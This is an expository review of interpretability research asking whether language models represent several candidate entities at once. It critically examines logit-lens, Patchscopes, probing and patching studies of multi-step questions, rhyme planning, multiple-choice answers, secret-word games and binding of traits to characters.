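The scores of several countries rise in the middle layers. The top country sometimes becomes the most probable next token, although a country's name makes no sense after "The calling code is +". In later layers the country scores fall while the scores of the final answers rise. For the question about the first letter of a banana's colour, Llama-2-13B switched from colours to letters around layer 30 of 40.

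To find out where in the prompt this happens, Shalev and colleagues set the hidden states at all positions except the last to zero, one layer at a time. In Llama-2-13B, doing this in the early layers greatly lowered the probability of the model's answer, but it had much less effect after layer 15 and almost none from layer 25 onwards. By then the last position contains the information needed for the answer, so the shift from countries to answers takes place there.

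Their main argument for parallel processing is that the intermediate and final answers appear in the same order. For each prompt, they sorted the countries by middle-layer score and listed the last-layer score of each country's matching final answer. If the top countries are France, Belgium and Canada, the second list starts with the scores of Paris, Brussels and Ottawa. They then averaged the scores at each position across prompts, kept the first ten positions, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists. This correlation is 1 if both lists have the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.

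The correlation for capitals in Llama-2-13B was 0.99. Of the 56 combinations of a model and a question type, 33 had correlations of at least 0.9 at two thirds of the model's depth, but seven had negative correlations. Llama-3's correlation reached 0.9 for only four of the 14 question types and was −0.10 for capitals.

Shalev and colleagues reason that if a model had merely learned to associate bananas with "yellow" and, separately, with "y", nothing would make the weaker letters follow the same order as the weaker colours. That would be a good argument if the orders matched within individual prompts.

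### What the correlations leave open

A high R² is possible even if every hidden state contains only one country. Suppose the middle layer gives the correct country a score of 10 and all others 0, and the last layer does the same for the capitals. The regression then only has to match each country to its capital to reach an R² of 1. A better test would use only the prompts in which France has the highest score and check whether a higher score for Belgium goes with a higher score for Brussels.

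The matching order doesn't require several countries per state either, because it was computed on averages. Suppose the last layer gives one capital a score of 10 and all others 0, and that capital's country ranks first in 60% of the prompts, second in 20% and third in 10%. The average scores of the capitals in the first three places are then 6, 2 and 1. The country averages also fall with each place, because the countries were sorted in descending order. The correlation is perfect, although only one capital scored above 0 in each prompt. Computing the correlation separately for each prompt would avoid this problem.

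Scores within a category may also move together. Suppose half of the variation in every capital's score comes from something that raises or lowers all capitals equally, and this common part can be predicted from the country scores. The regression can then reach an R² of 0.5 without linking any country to its capital. Subtracting each prompt's average country score and average capital score before fitting would remove the common part. This problem doesn't affect the matching order, since adding the same amount to every capital's score doesn't change their order.

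The order is more vulnerable than R² in another way, though. The United States and the United Kingdom may get fairly high scores for almost any person, and so may "dollar" and "pound". This would help produce a matching order even if the two lists were unrelated in a given prompt. It wouldn't raise R², which only measures variation around each answer's own average.

The calling codes have the highest R² in three of the four models, but their first digit depends mostly on the region. African codes begin with 2, and European ones mostly with 3 or 4. A hidden state that contained only "somewhere in Africa" would raise the scores of many African countries and of the digit 2. Such a generic state could produce a high R² without representing any particular country. Capitals and currencies are better evidence because predicting them requires more than knowing the region.

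Using one token for each name causes further problems. Shalev and colleagues use "P" to represent "Pound", although "Peso" may well begin with the same token. In questions about a country's Spanish name, the intermediate and final answers can be identical, as with Argentina, so a match between the two lists may be weak evidence of a second step. The results for capitals and calling codes largely hold, because those answers rarely share a token with the country's name.

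The most serious gap is that Shalev and colleagues did not directly test whether the intermediate answer causes the final one, as they acknowledge. The model could use the person's name to work out the country and the calling code separately, and the regression would succeed just as well because both depend on the same person. Their zeroing experiment doesn't rule this out, since it removes whole positions rather than individual countries. The invented names partly address the problem, because the model has no stored calling code for Scarlett Evans. But the list also includes names like Evelyn Garcia and Luna Patel, and a surname can suggest a currency as directly as it suggests a country.

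The remaining findings are that countries could be read from these models before the final answer, that the country scores predicted the answer even for invented people, and that the second set replaced the first. These findings fit both the parallel account and a single bridge entity.

### Intervening on one bridge entity

Two other studies from 2024 did more to test causality, but each looked for only one intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is named". The intermediate answer, or bridge entity, in this example is Stevie Wonder.

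They first compared this prompt with one about the singer of "Thriller". If the model resolves the description, the logit lens should show a higher probability for "Stevie" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" than at the end of "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, this happened in 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

To test the second step, they moved the hidden state very slightly in the direction that raises Stevie Wonder's score fastest. They then checked whether the prediction for the two-step prompt moved closer to the prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named". It did in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases in the three models, compared with 50% expected by chance, as before. The test counts any movement in the right direction, however small, so it doesn't show how much the answer depends on the bridge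 entity.

In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Success in one test hardly predicted success in the other, since separate success rates of 71% and 64% would give 45% if the tests were independent. Results varied widely between types of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests in more than 64% of cases.

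Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, took more care to exclude direct recall. They dropped a question if the model could still answer it with the song removed ("The spouse of the performer is") or with the relation removed ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model describe the entity in words. This method can show full names, and it often detects entities in early layers where the logit lens doesn't.

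In Llama-3 8B, the bridge entity was readable at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in 46% of the correctly answered questions, first appearing at layer 8.9 on average. The final answer was readable at the last token in 74%, first appearing at layer 13.5 on average. The bridge entity also appeared at an earlier layer than the final answer, on average, in the other five models. Biran and colleagues tested whether information passes between the two positions by blocking the last token's attention to the earlier one in seven layers at a time. They combined this test with two ways of looking for the bridge entity at the last token, and found signs of a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions.

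"Hopping Too Late" also studies questions that a model answered wrongly although it could answer both steps separately. The proposed explanation is that the bridge entity sometimes appears too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second step. The paper tests this by feeding the hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one. This produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and token. The result supports the explanation, but a question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the successes may be luck.

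Their data complicate the handover that Shalev and colleagues describe. In Llama-3 8B, the bridge entity was readable at the last token in 37% of the correctly answered questions, but it first became readable at layer 14.3 on average, slightly after the final answer. The order was the same in Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 70B. These averages cover different questions, because each includes only the questions where that entity was found, and Patchscopes may detect the answer earlier than the logit lens does. Still, they suggest that the computation at the last position doesn't always go through the bridge entity before reaching the answer.

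Biran and colleagues write that other routes to the answer most likely exist. Their search also couldn't have found a second candidate, because if Patchscopes had produced Paul McCartney as well as John Lennon, they would have counted only Lennon. Their results are therefore good evidence that a model often arrives at a bridge entity before the answer, but little evidence about whether it considers other candidates at the same time.

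### Tasks without a visible intermediate answer

Newer work suggests that no single account covers all two-step questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models ten solved examples of a task and then a new case. One task was to turn "bogus" into "auténtico", the Spanish translation of its opposite, "authentic". Another was to name the birth year of a film's director. They analyzed only cases in which the model could also solve each step separately.

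They then recorded how high the intermediate answer ranked in the logit lens at its best layer and position. In Llama-3 3B, the opposite word was clearly visible in almost every translation, while almost no film question showed a trace of the director. Over all tasks, the intermediate answer either reached first or second place or never made the top ten in 82% of cases. An average over many questions can therefore mix cases where the intermediate answer appears with cases where it doesn't, which is another reason to doubt averaged curves. Whether the model answered correctly was only weakly related to how visible the intermediate answer was.

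Khandelwal and Pavlick explain the difference by geometry. If adding one fixed vector to any film title's input vector gives roughly the output vector of its director's birth year, the model could use this shortcut without first identifying the director. They measured how well such a vector fits each of 12 tasks, and the fit explained 65% of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate answer was. This is a correlation over only 12 tasks, so it doesn't prove that the shortcut makes the intermediate answer less visible.

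A patching experiment supports the distinction. The researchers ran the model on one word with German as the target language, took the hidden state in which the intermediate answer was most visible, and inserted it into a run on a second word with Spanish as the target. The original Spanish answer became much less likely, and the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite became more likely, as expected if the model uses the inserted intermediate answer as a bridge entity. However, the German answer also became more likely, so the patch carried more than the intermediate answer. The effects were smaller in the company questions they patched, but among those questions, they were larger where the intermediate answer had been visible than where it hadn't.

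Some of the tasks Khandelwal and Pavlick test can be solved by two routes with different intermediate answers. To add 10 to 699 and double the result, a model can add first and get 709, or it can double first, get 1398 and then add 20. One hidden state could contain both 709 and 1398. But the score they use takes only the stronger of the two, so it can't show whether both are present.

Other recent studies still find that the steps occur in order. In the model examined by *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the bridge entity has a high probability by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rises only afterward, at a later token. *ACE* (2025) reports that in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, neurons that represent the unstated intermediate subject trigger the neurons for the next piece of information.

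Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports similar evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Once "France" is active in a set of representations called the J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent, and these representations causally affect its performance. This shows that one intermediate answer can serve several second steps, but the parallel account requires evidence that several intermediate answers go through the same second step.

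### When the final answer appears first

The recent study closest to the parallel account is *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used Patchscopes on questions of two to four steps that GPT-J and Llama-3 8B answered correctly. If the models solved the steps one after another, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer.

| Steps in the question (Llama-3 8B) | First bridge entity, at the subject of the question | Final answer, at the last token |
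|---|---|---|
| Two | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| Three | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| Four | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

Each number is the average layer at which an entity was first readable. The expected order holds for two-step questions and is reversed for four-step questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers retrieve many possibly relevant facts at once, and that attention in later layers selects the answer from them. They call this a "superposition of probabilistic reasoning paths".

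The reversal is evidence against a strict sequence in long questions, but it may have a simpler explanation. If a question ends by asking for a capital, the last few words may already favour well-known capitals, some of which will be correct. Liu and colleagues compare this early signal to intuition. They also warn that Patchscopes gives noisy results for early layers and that its output can include a relevant entity by accident. However, the reversal for four-step questions in Llama-3 remained after they filtered the output.

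To test whether the early signal matters, they damaged one part of the model's computation at a time by replacing it with its value from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, damaging the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than damaging them at the subject did. In Llama-3, which was better at these questions, the same damage had much less effect. So the weaker model seems to rely more on early guesses. But each replacement changes everything in the damaged part. To show that several paths contribute, the researchers would have to replace one candidate, such as the second most likely country, and find that only that country's answer changes.

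## What is represented when several answers would do or none has been written down?

Frida Kahlo was born in one country, so a model answering a question about that country gains little by representing a second candidate. But a request for three Chinese cities has dozens of good answers, a rhyming line can end in several words, and the host of a guessing game can pick any word. If models do represent several entities at once, that should be easier to detect in tasks like these.

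### Listing three cities

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. For China, both models wrote Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. A model could produce such a list by recalling one new city at each step, or by recalling all of them every time and suppressing the ones it has already written.

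To find out which, Yan and Jia applied the logit lens at the last token before each answer. They applied it to what each attention and feed-forward component adds to the hidden state, rather than to the hidden state itself. A component's score for a word is positive if it makes the word more likely and negative if it makes the word less likely.

In the middle layers, attention mostly brings in the name of the country. The feed-forward components then raise the scores of all three cities at every step of the list. From about layer 28 of 32, both attention and the feed-forward components lower the scores of the cities already written. For example, when the model has written Beijing and is about to write Shanghai, it first raises Beijing's score again and then lowers it.

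Interventions confirmed that earlier answers affect the next one. Yan and Jia added noise to the earlier answers, then restored one part of the computation at a time. Restoring the most important parts raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. They also blocked the last token's attention to the earlier answers and compared what the feed-forward components added with and without that attention. Attending to the earlier answers lowered those answers' scores, as expected, but also raised the scores of new ones, so having "Beijing" in the text helps the model recall Shanghai.

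The best evidence for several candidates comes from the first step, when none of the cities is in the text yet. At the third step, a high score for Beijing could reflect the word "Beijing" two lines above. But the published scores are averages over many lists, so even at the first step the model might represent only one city for each list, and different cities for different lists.

The state could also be generic. Yan and Jia tracked only the answers that the model went on to write, so a state that contained just "Chinese city" might give the same result. Scoring other cities would help test this. If Shenzhen, a correct answer that the model didn't write, scored as high as Shanghai, the model would be recalling a larger set or only the category. If Osaka scored as high too, the state would probably not even be specific to China.

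The scores also cover only the first token of each answer. Llama's first two films for Meryl Streep were "The Devil Wears Prada" and "The Iron Lady", which both start with "The", so the lens can't show the model suppressing one while promoting the other. This is less of a problem for cities. The city sample is also less selective, because Yan and Jia kept only lists with three correct answers, which made up about 70% of the city lists but only 10% to 15% of the song and film lists.

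None of this shows that the representation of Guangzhou has any effect while the model is writing Beijing. Recalling the whole set at every step may be simpler than recalling one city at a time, in which case the extra candidates are a by-product.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found two candidates in a single run, so averaging isn't a concern. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

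The researchers expected the model to write most of the second line before choosing a rhyme at the last word. To trace where "rabbit" came from, they built a substitute for the model's feed-forward components out of 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at any time, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a word or a sound. They traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

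This is better evidence than an undecided prediction. The next token after the line break was "His", so the two rhymes weren't competing to be the next word, and neither of them is in the prompt. The rabbit features were active only at the line break, not at "carrot", which is evidence against "carrot" having brought in "rabbit" by association. Features at the same token can belong to different layers, so both words were present at one position but not necessarily in one hidden state.

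Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. Suppressing both rhymes and adding "green" at the line break made the model more likely to end on "green". The same change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The injected word could override the rhyme, as when the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". With "rabbit" injected, one line ended in "timid hare", which suggests the feature encodes the animal at least as much as the word.

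These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the leading candidate, but weaker evidence about the runner-up. When "habit" replaces "rabbit", the model may have used a representation of "habit" it already had, or later layers could have worked out "habit" from the sound features, which were still active. Injecting a word, like any steering, doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

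It is unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned words that none of their 30 million features represent. They say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. One objection, made on a project page on the funding platform Manifund, is that Anthropic's evidence for planning comes from a single prompt. That is a fair description of the detailed tracing that found "rabbit" and "habit" together, but the injection result covers 25 poems. *What’s the plan?* (2026), a follow-up that compares several models, describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

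*What's the plan?* also mentions another kind of evidence for implicit planning. When a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that justifies this answer. The argument is that the model must have represented the answer before it wrote the reasoning. That is plausible, but the suggested answer stays in the prompt throughout, so the model could also move towards it one sentence at a time.

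### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, because every candidate is in the prompt and a probe can detect it there even if the model does nothing with it. The prompt doesn't show which option is right, so a study can usefully look for that instead.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 school science questions with four options each, and 100 prompts that state an object's colour and then ask what it is.

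They first trained a yes/no probe on the hidden state at the line break after each option to predict whether that option is correct. The probe did poorly in early layers and well in later ones. Although they trained it on the science questions, it also ranked the right colour first in every colour prompt, from layer 12 onward in Llama and layer 20 onward in Qwen. The colour result is less impressive than it looks because the question mentions no colour other than the right one.

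So the model seems to judge each option soon after reading it. These judgements are in four different hidden states, one per option, rather than together in one state. Some information does carry over between options. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the letter C differ depending on whether B was correct.

Wong and colleagues then trained a second probe to pick the winner after the model had read all four options. The probe could identify the winner in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in late layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

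To test whether the probe was reading an option's letter or its position in the list, they shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, so that a list might be labeled C, A, D, B. They didn't retrain the probe. At the line break after the last option, the probe still identified the winning option's position but not its new letter. Close to the answer, it identified the letter but no longer the position. The model apparently selects an option before it determines the letter.

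They tested the yes/no probe's direction by patching. They swapped either the letters or the texts of a question's correct option and a wrong one, then inserted values from the original run along this single direction. They measured how much of the original answer letter's score this restored, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Inserted values matched by | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
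|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues infer that the direction is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that it marks an option as correct. Suppose the correct answer, white, is first under A, and the swap puts white under B and grey under A. Matching by letter moves the mark to grey, and the model shifts towards answering A. Matching by text puts the mark on white, which already had it, so little changes. Under either explanation, the model uses what it has stored about individual options.

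Patching the winner probe's directions, by contrast, had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at the word "Answer", but a strong effect at the opening bracket, the last token before the letter. The probe can therefore read the model's early choice before patching these directions has much effect on the answer. The model may produce the letter using the marks at the individual options rather than the summary at the end of the list. Wong and colleagues also warn that the two models are small.

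The main limitation in testing for several candidates is that the winner probe uses a softmax, which can't show whether the runner-up is still represented. A better test would use questions with two acceptable options and a separate yes/no detector for each place in the list.

### Secret words

In hangman, the host picks a secret word and has to keep the same one for the whole game while the other player guesses letters. No candidate word appears in the prompt. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can play the host.

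After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. They used five candidates that fitted all the letters so far, one of which was the revealed word. The model passed if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. They ran 50 games in each condition.

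| Model | Sees only the conversation | Also keeps its earlier reasoning | Also keeps a private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-OSS 120B often failed by saying yes to several words, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to fail by rejecting all of them. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, didn't help and scored between 0% and 14%. The same problem appeared when the models played a patient with a secret illness for a medical student to diagnose. With only the conversation to go on, they passed 2% to 26% of these games.

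The models in this study reason before they reply and may well pick a word then, but standard chat interfaces delete this reasoning before the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that a model that sees only the conversation can't both keep a secret and answer consistently. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzzy" both fit everything said so far. The model receives the same input whichever word is the secret, so it gives the same answer (or the same mix of answers) to the next guess, which can't be right for both words.

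The proof assumes that the secret could be either word after the same conversation. It therefore doesn't cover a model that always picks "apple", which could pick the same word again on every turn. Hidden states could also preserve a choice without any private text, because the model computes practically the same states for the opening message on every turn. If those states encoded one word, the answers in every copy of the conversation could be consistent with it. The low scores suggest that this rarely happens, or that the choice is too weak to control later answers.

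*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's choice from turn to turn in a game of twenty questions. The model secretly picked one of ten numbers or ten things from a numbered list. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked for the list number of the chosen item.

GPT-4o changed its choice in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 100% and 12%. In the results Luo and colleagues report, every model changed its choice at least once in 94% or more of its games. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because they turned it off for the models that answered without extended reasoning. The other player might not notice the changes, since a second model used to check GPT-4o's answers for contradictions found none.

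Luo and colleagues asked each model for its choice and, where they could, recorded the probabilities of the ten list numbers. They didn't read hidden states, despite the word "probing" in the title. A changed choice may reflect only a small shift in these probabilities. DeepSeek-v3.1 changed its choice of thing in 38% of turns, although the average KL divergence from one turn to the next was only 0.09. Seed-1.6 changed its choice of number in just 17% of turns, with a much larger average divergence of 0.99. DeepSeek may have given several items almost equal probability throughout, so that a small shift was enough to change which one was most probable.

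Fine-tuning can make the choice more stable. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those after the first turn. The trained model changed its choice on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but still changed it at least once in 95% of games.

Behaviour across turns shows whether a choice persists, but not what the hidden states contained. If a model reveals "jazz" in one copy of the game and "fuzzy" in another, its hidden states may have represented both words from the start, or they may have represented neither, and the model made up a word that fit when asked. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to read the hidden states during the game, before asking for the word.

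### Reading an unspoken choice

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a one-turn version of this game in which the researchers did read hidden states. For each of fourteen categories, such as sports, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item and then name it in one word.

They read the states with a new method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the hidden state would affect the model's final hidden states at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J, which they apply before the model's output matrix U:

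p = softmax(U · norm(J h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. If J changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. The Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers than the logit lens. The researchers also report that the tuned lens tends to show the final output early and miss intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, a bias one would expect from its training target.

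"Soccer" scored high in the lens at the colon just before the answer, and the model then named soccer. The researchers then replaced the soccer part of the hidden states with an equally large rugby part at every token, and the model named rugby. They repeated this across categories, swapping in items that hadn't been among the model's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

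For ten candidates in each category, the lens scores also had a similar order to the model's output scores, so the lens shows rivals to the chosen item. But the colon is a poor place to look for them, because the next token is the answer and any method that reads the coming prediction would find the same ranking. The swap tests only the leading candidate.

Other experiments in the study avoid this problem, because the model is writing about something else. In one, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the lens over a range of layers, and "lemon" was sometimes near the top. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones, as in two-step questions. A third task was to count the characters in each line of a text. After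 a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

These lists could mean that a state contains several candidates, or they could come from a single imprecise estimate, "about forty", if its direction overlaps with those of 39 and 41. The same goes for orange and lemon. Removing one candidate at a time would help tell these explanations apart.

To estimate how much the model can hold in this form, the researchers approximated each hidden state as a sum of a few word directions from the lens. They found that no more than about 25 were meaningfully active at once, and that together these made up at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. The 25 can include words that describe the task rather than rival answers. In the citrus experiment, "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused" were among the words near the top at some layers. The lens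 covers only single-token words, so a state could also contain entities that the lens can't show.

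## Can one token carry information about several described characters or objects?

Candidate cities, rhymes or secret words compete because the model can write only one of them next, but the characters in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." don't, since both statements are true. A hidden state that contains both characters shows that one vector can hold two entities, which a parallel search would also require, but it doesn't indicate that the model is searching in parallel.

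The model has to link each trait to the right character, just as it has to link red to the square and blue to the circle. Researchers call this the binding problem.

### Labels that link names to attributes

A model can solve the binding problem without putting two characters into one hidden state. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add a kind of numbered label to their hidden states. In the example, the states at "Alice" and "tall" would both contain label 1, and those at "Bob" and "cool" would contain label 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the trait with Bob's label. The labels are vectors, and the model simply adds them:

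state at "tall" = vector for "tall" + binding vector 1

Feng and Steinhardt mostly studied LLaMA-30B, with prompts such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To isolate the labels, they averaged the state at the second country over 500 samples and subtracted the average state at the first. Because the countries vary across prompts, their effects average out, leaving the difference between the two binding vectors. Adding this difference to the state at "France" and subtracting it from the state at "Thailand" should swap the labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

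| Change to the hidden states | Original answer kept, first person | Original answer kept, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Labels swapped on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Labels swapped on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Labels swapped on both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing because the second swap restores the original answers, as it should if the answers depend only on whether the labels match. If the swaps worked by damaging the states, two should do more damage than one. The average difference could also reflect the positions of the words. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt made the model process the two names, and then the two countries, as if they had traded places in the text, and the answers hardly changed.

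The labels aren't specific to one kind of question. In prompts with three people, where chance is 33%, binding vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes were 71% accurate on a task about capitals, compared with 88% for that task's own vectors. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, reports that labels based on order become unreliable in the middle of a long list, and that models supplement them with two other mechanisms, one of which relies on the words themselves.

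With labels of this kind, the facts about Alice and Bob remain at different tokens. To find out who lives where, a researcher has to combine the states of several tokens, as *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) does. These labels alone would not let a researcher read both characters from a single token.

### Two characters at one full stop

Bogdan and Lindsey looked for tokens that carry information about several characters by applying their multi-slot probe to Qwen3-32B's hidden states for texts about eight characters. Random guessing among the 15 traits would be 6.7% accurate. They repeated the analysis on two other models, and on conversations in which the user and the assistant take turns describing characters.

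| Model and text | One slot | Two slots | Three slots | Four slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, list of characters | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, list of characters | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, list of characters | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, conversation | 29.2% | 46.9% | 53.9% | 56.4% |

These averages combine easy and hard cases. Of the 144 predictions per prompt, 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that got these 60 right and guessed the rest would score about 46%, close to the actual result with two slots.

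The breakdown by character fits this estimate. For example, when the model is reading about the sixth character, the probe identifies that character's trait almost perfectly and the fifth character's trait well. Its accuracy is much lower for the second, third and fourth characters, but it can still clearly identify the first character's trait far into the text. The third slot accounts for much of this long-range information.

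A mix of states that each encode only one character can't explain high accuracy for both the current and the previous character. If the probe is right about the current character in 98% of states and about the previous one in 80%, for example, it must be right about both in at least 78%. The probe also can't succeed by detecting the trait's name, because the descriptions imply the trait without naming it. It may rely partly on recognising particular descriptions, since the prompts draw on a shared pool of them, but that would still be information about the previous character at a token that describes someone else.

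The two main slots use nearly unrelated directions. The correlation between their weights is 0.11, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about the direction for "the previous character was patient" from the direction for "the current character is patient". The second slot doesn't seem to be a rotated copy of the first either. Rotation would preserve the similarities between trait directions, so the correlation between the two slots' sets of similarities would be 1, but it is 0.34.

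These numbers describe the directions the probe reads from, which can differ from the directions the model writes to, as in the earlier example of overlapping directions. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that the probe can separate the two characters, but weaker evidence that the model stores them at right angles.

The independent classifiers for each combination of full stop and character were not highly accurate at any further positions. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that older characters are only weakly represented, rather than encoded in a form that the multi-slot probe misses. That is plausible, but each classifier had only about 8,000 training examples for states of 5,120 numbers, so some of the apparent weakness may come from a lack of data.

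In conversations, the same two slots appeared, for the current and previous characters, along with a slot for an earlier character described by whoever was speaking. No slot was reserved for the user or the assistant. It made no difference whether they described themselves or invented characters, although information from the user remained readable for slightly longer. The additional slots varied between models, and the smallest model had only the current and previous slots.

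### What the model uses the second copy for

So the tokens about Bob contain a copy of the earlier information about Alice. To test whether this copy affects the output, Bogdan and Lindsey used shorter texts that give each of six characters one sentence and one trait. They ran 200 trials on Qwen3-32B for each of four questions.

The first question was "Who came after Alice?" The original list describes Alice, Bob, Carol and David, in that order. A second version swaps Alice and Carol, so David follows Alice. Bob's and David's sentences are identical in both versions, but they come after different characters. The researchers took the hidden states for these two sentences from the second version and inserted them into the first. This moved the model's answer from Bob towards David, even though the states for Alice's sentence were unchanged.

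To see how the model uses the copy, they patched the attention keys and values separately. A token's key determines how much later tokens attend to it, and its value is the information those tokens then receive. Patching the keys had a larger effect. The model thus seems to locate a token marked "the previous character is Alice" and then retrieve the name from it.

The second question was whether any neighbouring characters have opposite traits. The researchers used steering here because patching wouldn't work: a state from a text with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there is one. At Bob's trait, "cool", they subtracted the direction for "the previous character is tall" from the state and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely.

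This worked when they changed the input to the feed-forward components, but not when they changed the keys and values. So the feed-forward components probably compare Bob with Alice while the model processes the text about Bob, before it reaches any question about them. They steered at only a tenth of the measured difference because stronger steering seemed to destroy Bob's own trait. As a comparison, they tried to create a conflict by changing the trait at Alice's own token. Steering in either direction made "yes" more likely, which looks like general damage.

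The copy had practically no effect on the answers to the other two questions. One was whether anyone in the list was tall. The researchers patched in states from a text in which Alice was tall. Patching Alice's sentence made the model answer yes, but patching Bob's sentence, which comes right after hers, did almost nothing. For the last question, the model had to name the tall character. The researchers patched in states from a version of the text with Alice's and Carol's traits swapped. The answer changed when they patched the sentences about Alice and Carol, but not when they patched the sentences that follow them.

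The result for "Is anyone tall?" is clearer. A single match anywhere in the list is enough for a yes, so Alice's unchanged sentence doesn't prevent that answer. In the test for the name, Alice's own tokens still mark her as tall, and the model may use this direct evidence instead of a copy. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model would use the copy if it lost access to Alice's tokens.

Both null results also depend on the assumption that Bob's tokens contain Alice's trait in these short lists. The probe's high accuracy comes from four-sentence descriptions, which give the model more text about each character. The first experiment shows that the short lists produce a usable copy of the previous character's name, but it doesn't show that they produce a copy of the trait. The steering experiment shows that later components respond to the trait direction, but the researchers added that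 direction themselves. Training the probe on the short lists would settle this.

Bogdan and Lindsey compare the overall pattern to blindsight, in which people react to things they say they can't see. They acknowledge that the comparison risks treating the model too much like a person. A more modest reading is that attention reads Alice's trait from where the model first stored it, while comparisons between neighbours use the copy because it is already there.

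### One word that belongs to two facts

In ordinary text, a model doesn't need to retrieve facts from the copy, because each character has their own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore wrote sentences in which one word completes two facts: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model learns both what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes only when it reaches "food". It then has to complete a statement such as "Alice is the one who prepares", without any reasoning in between.

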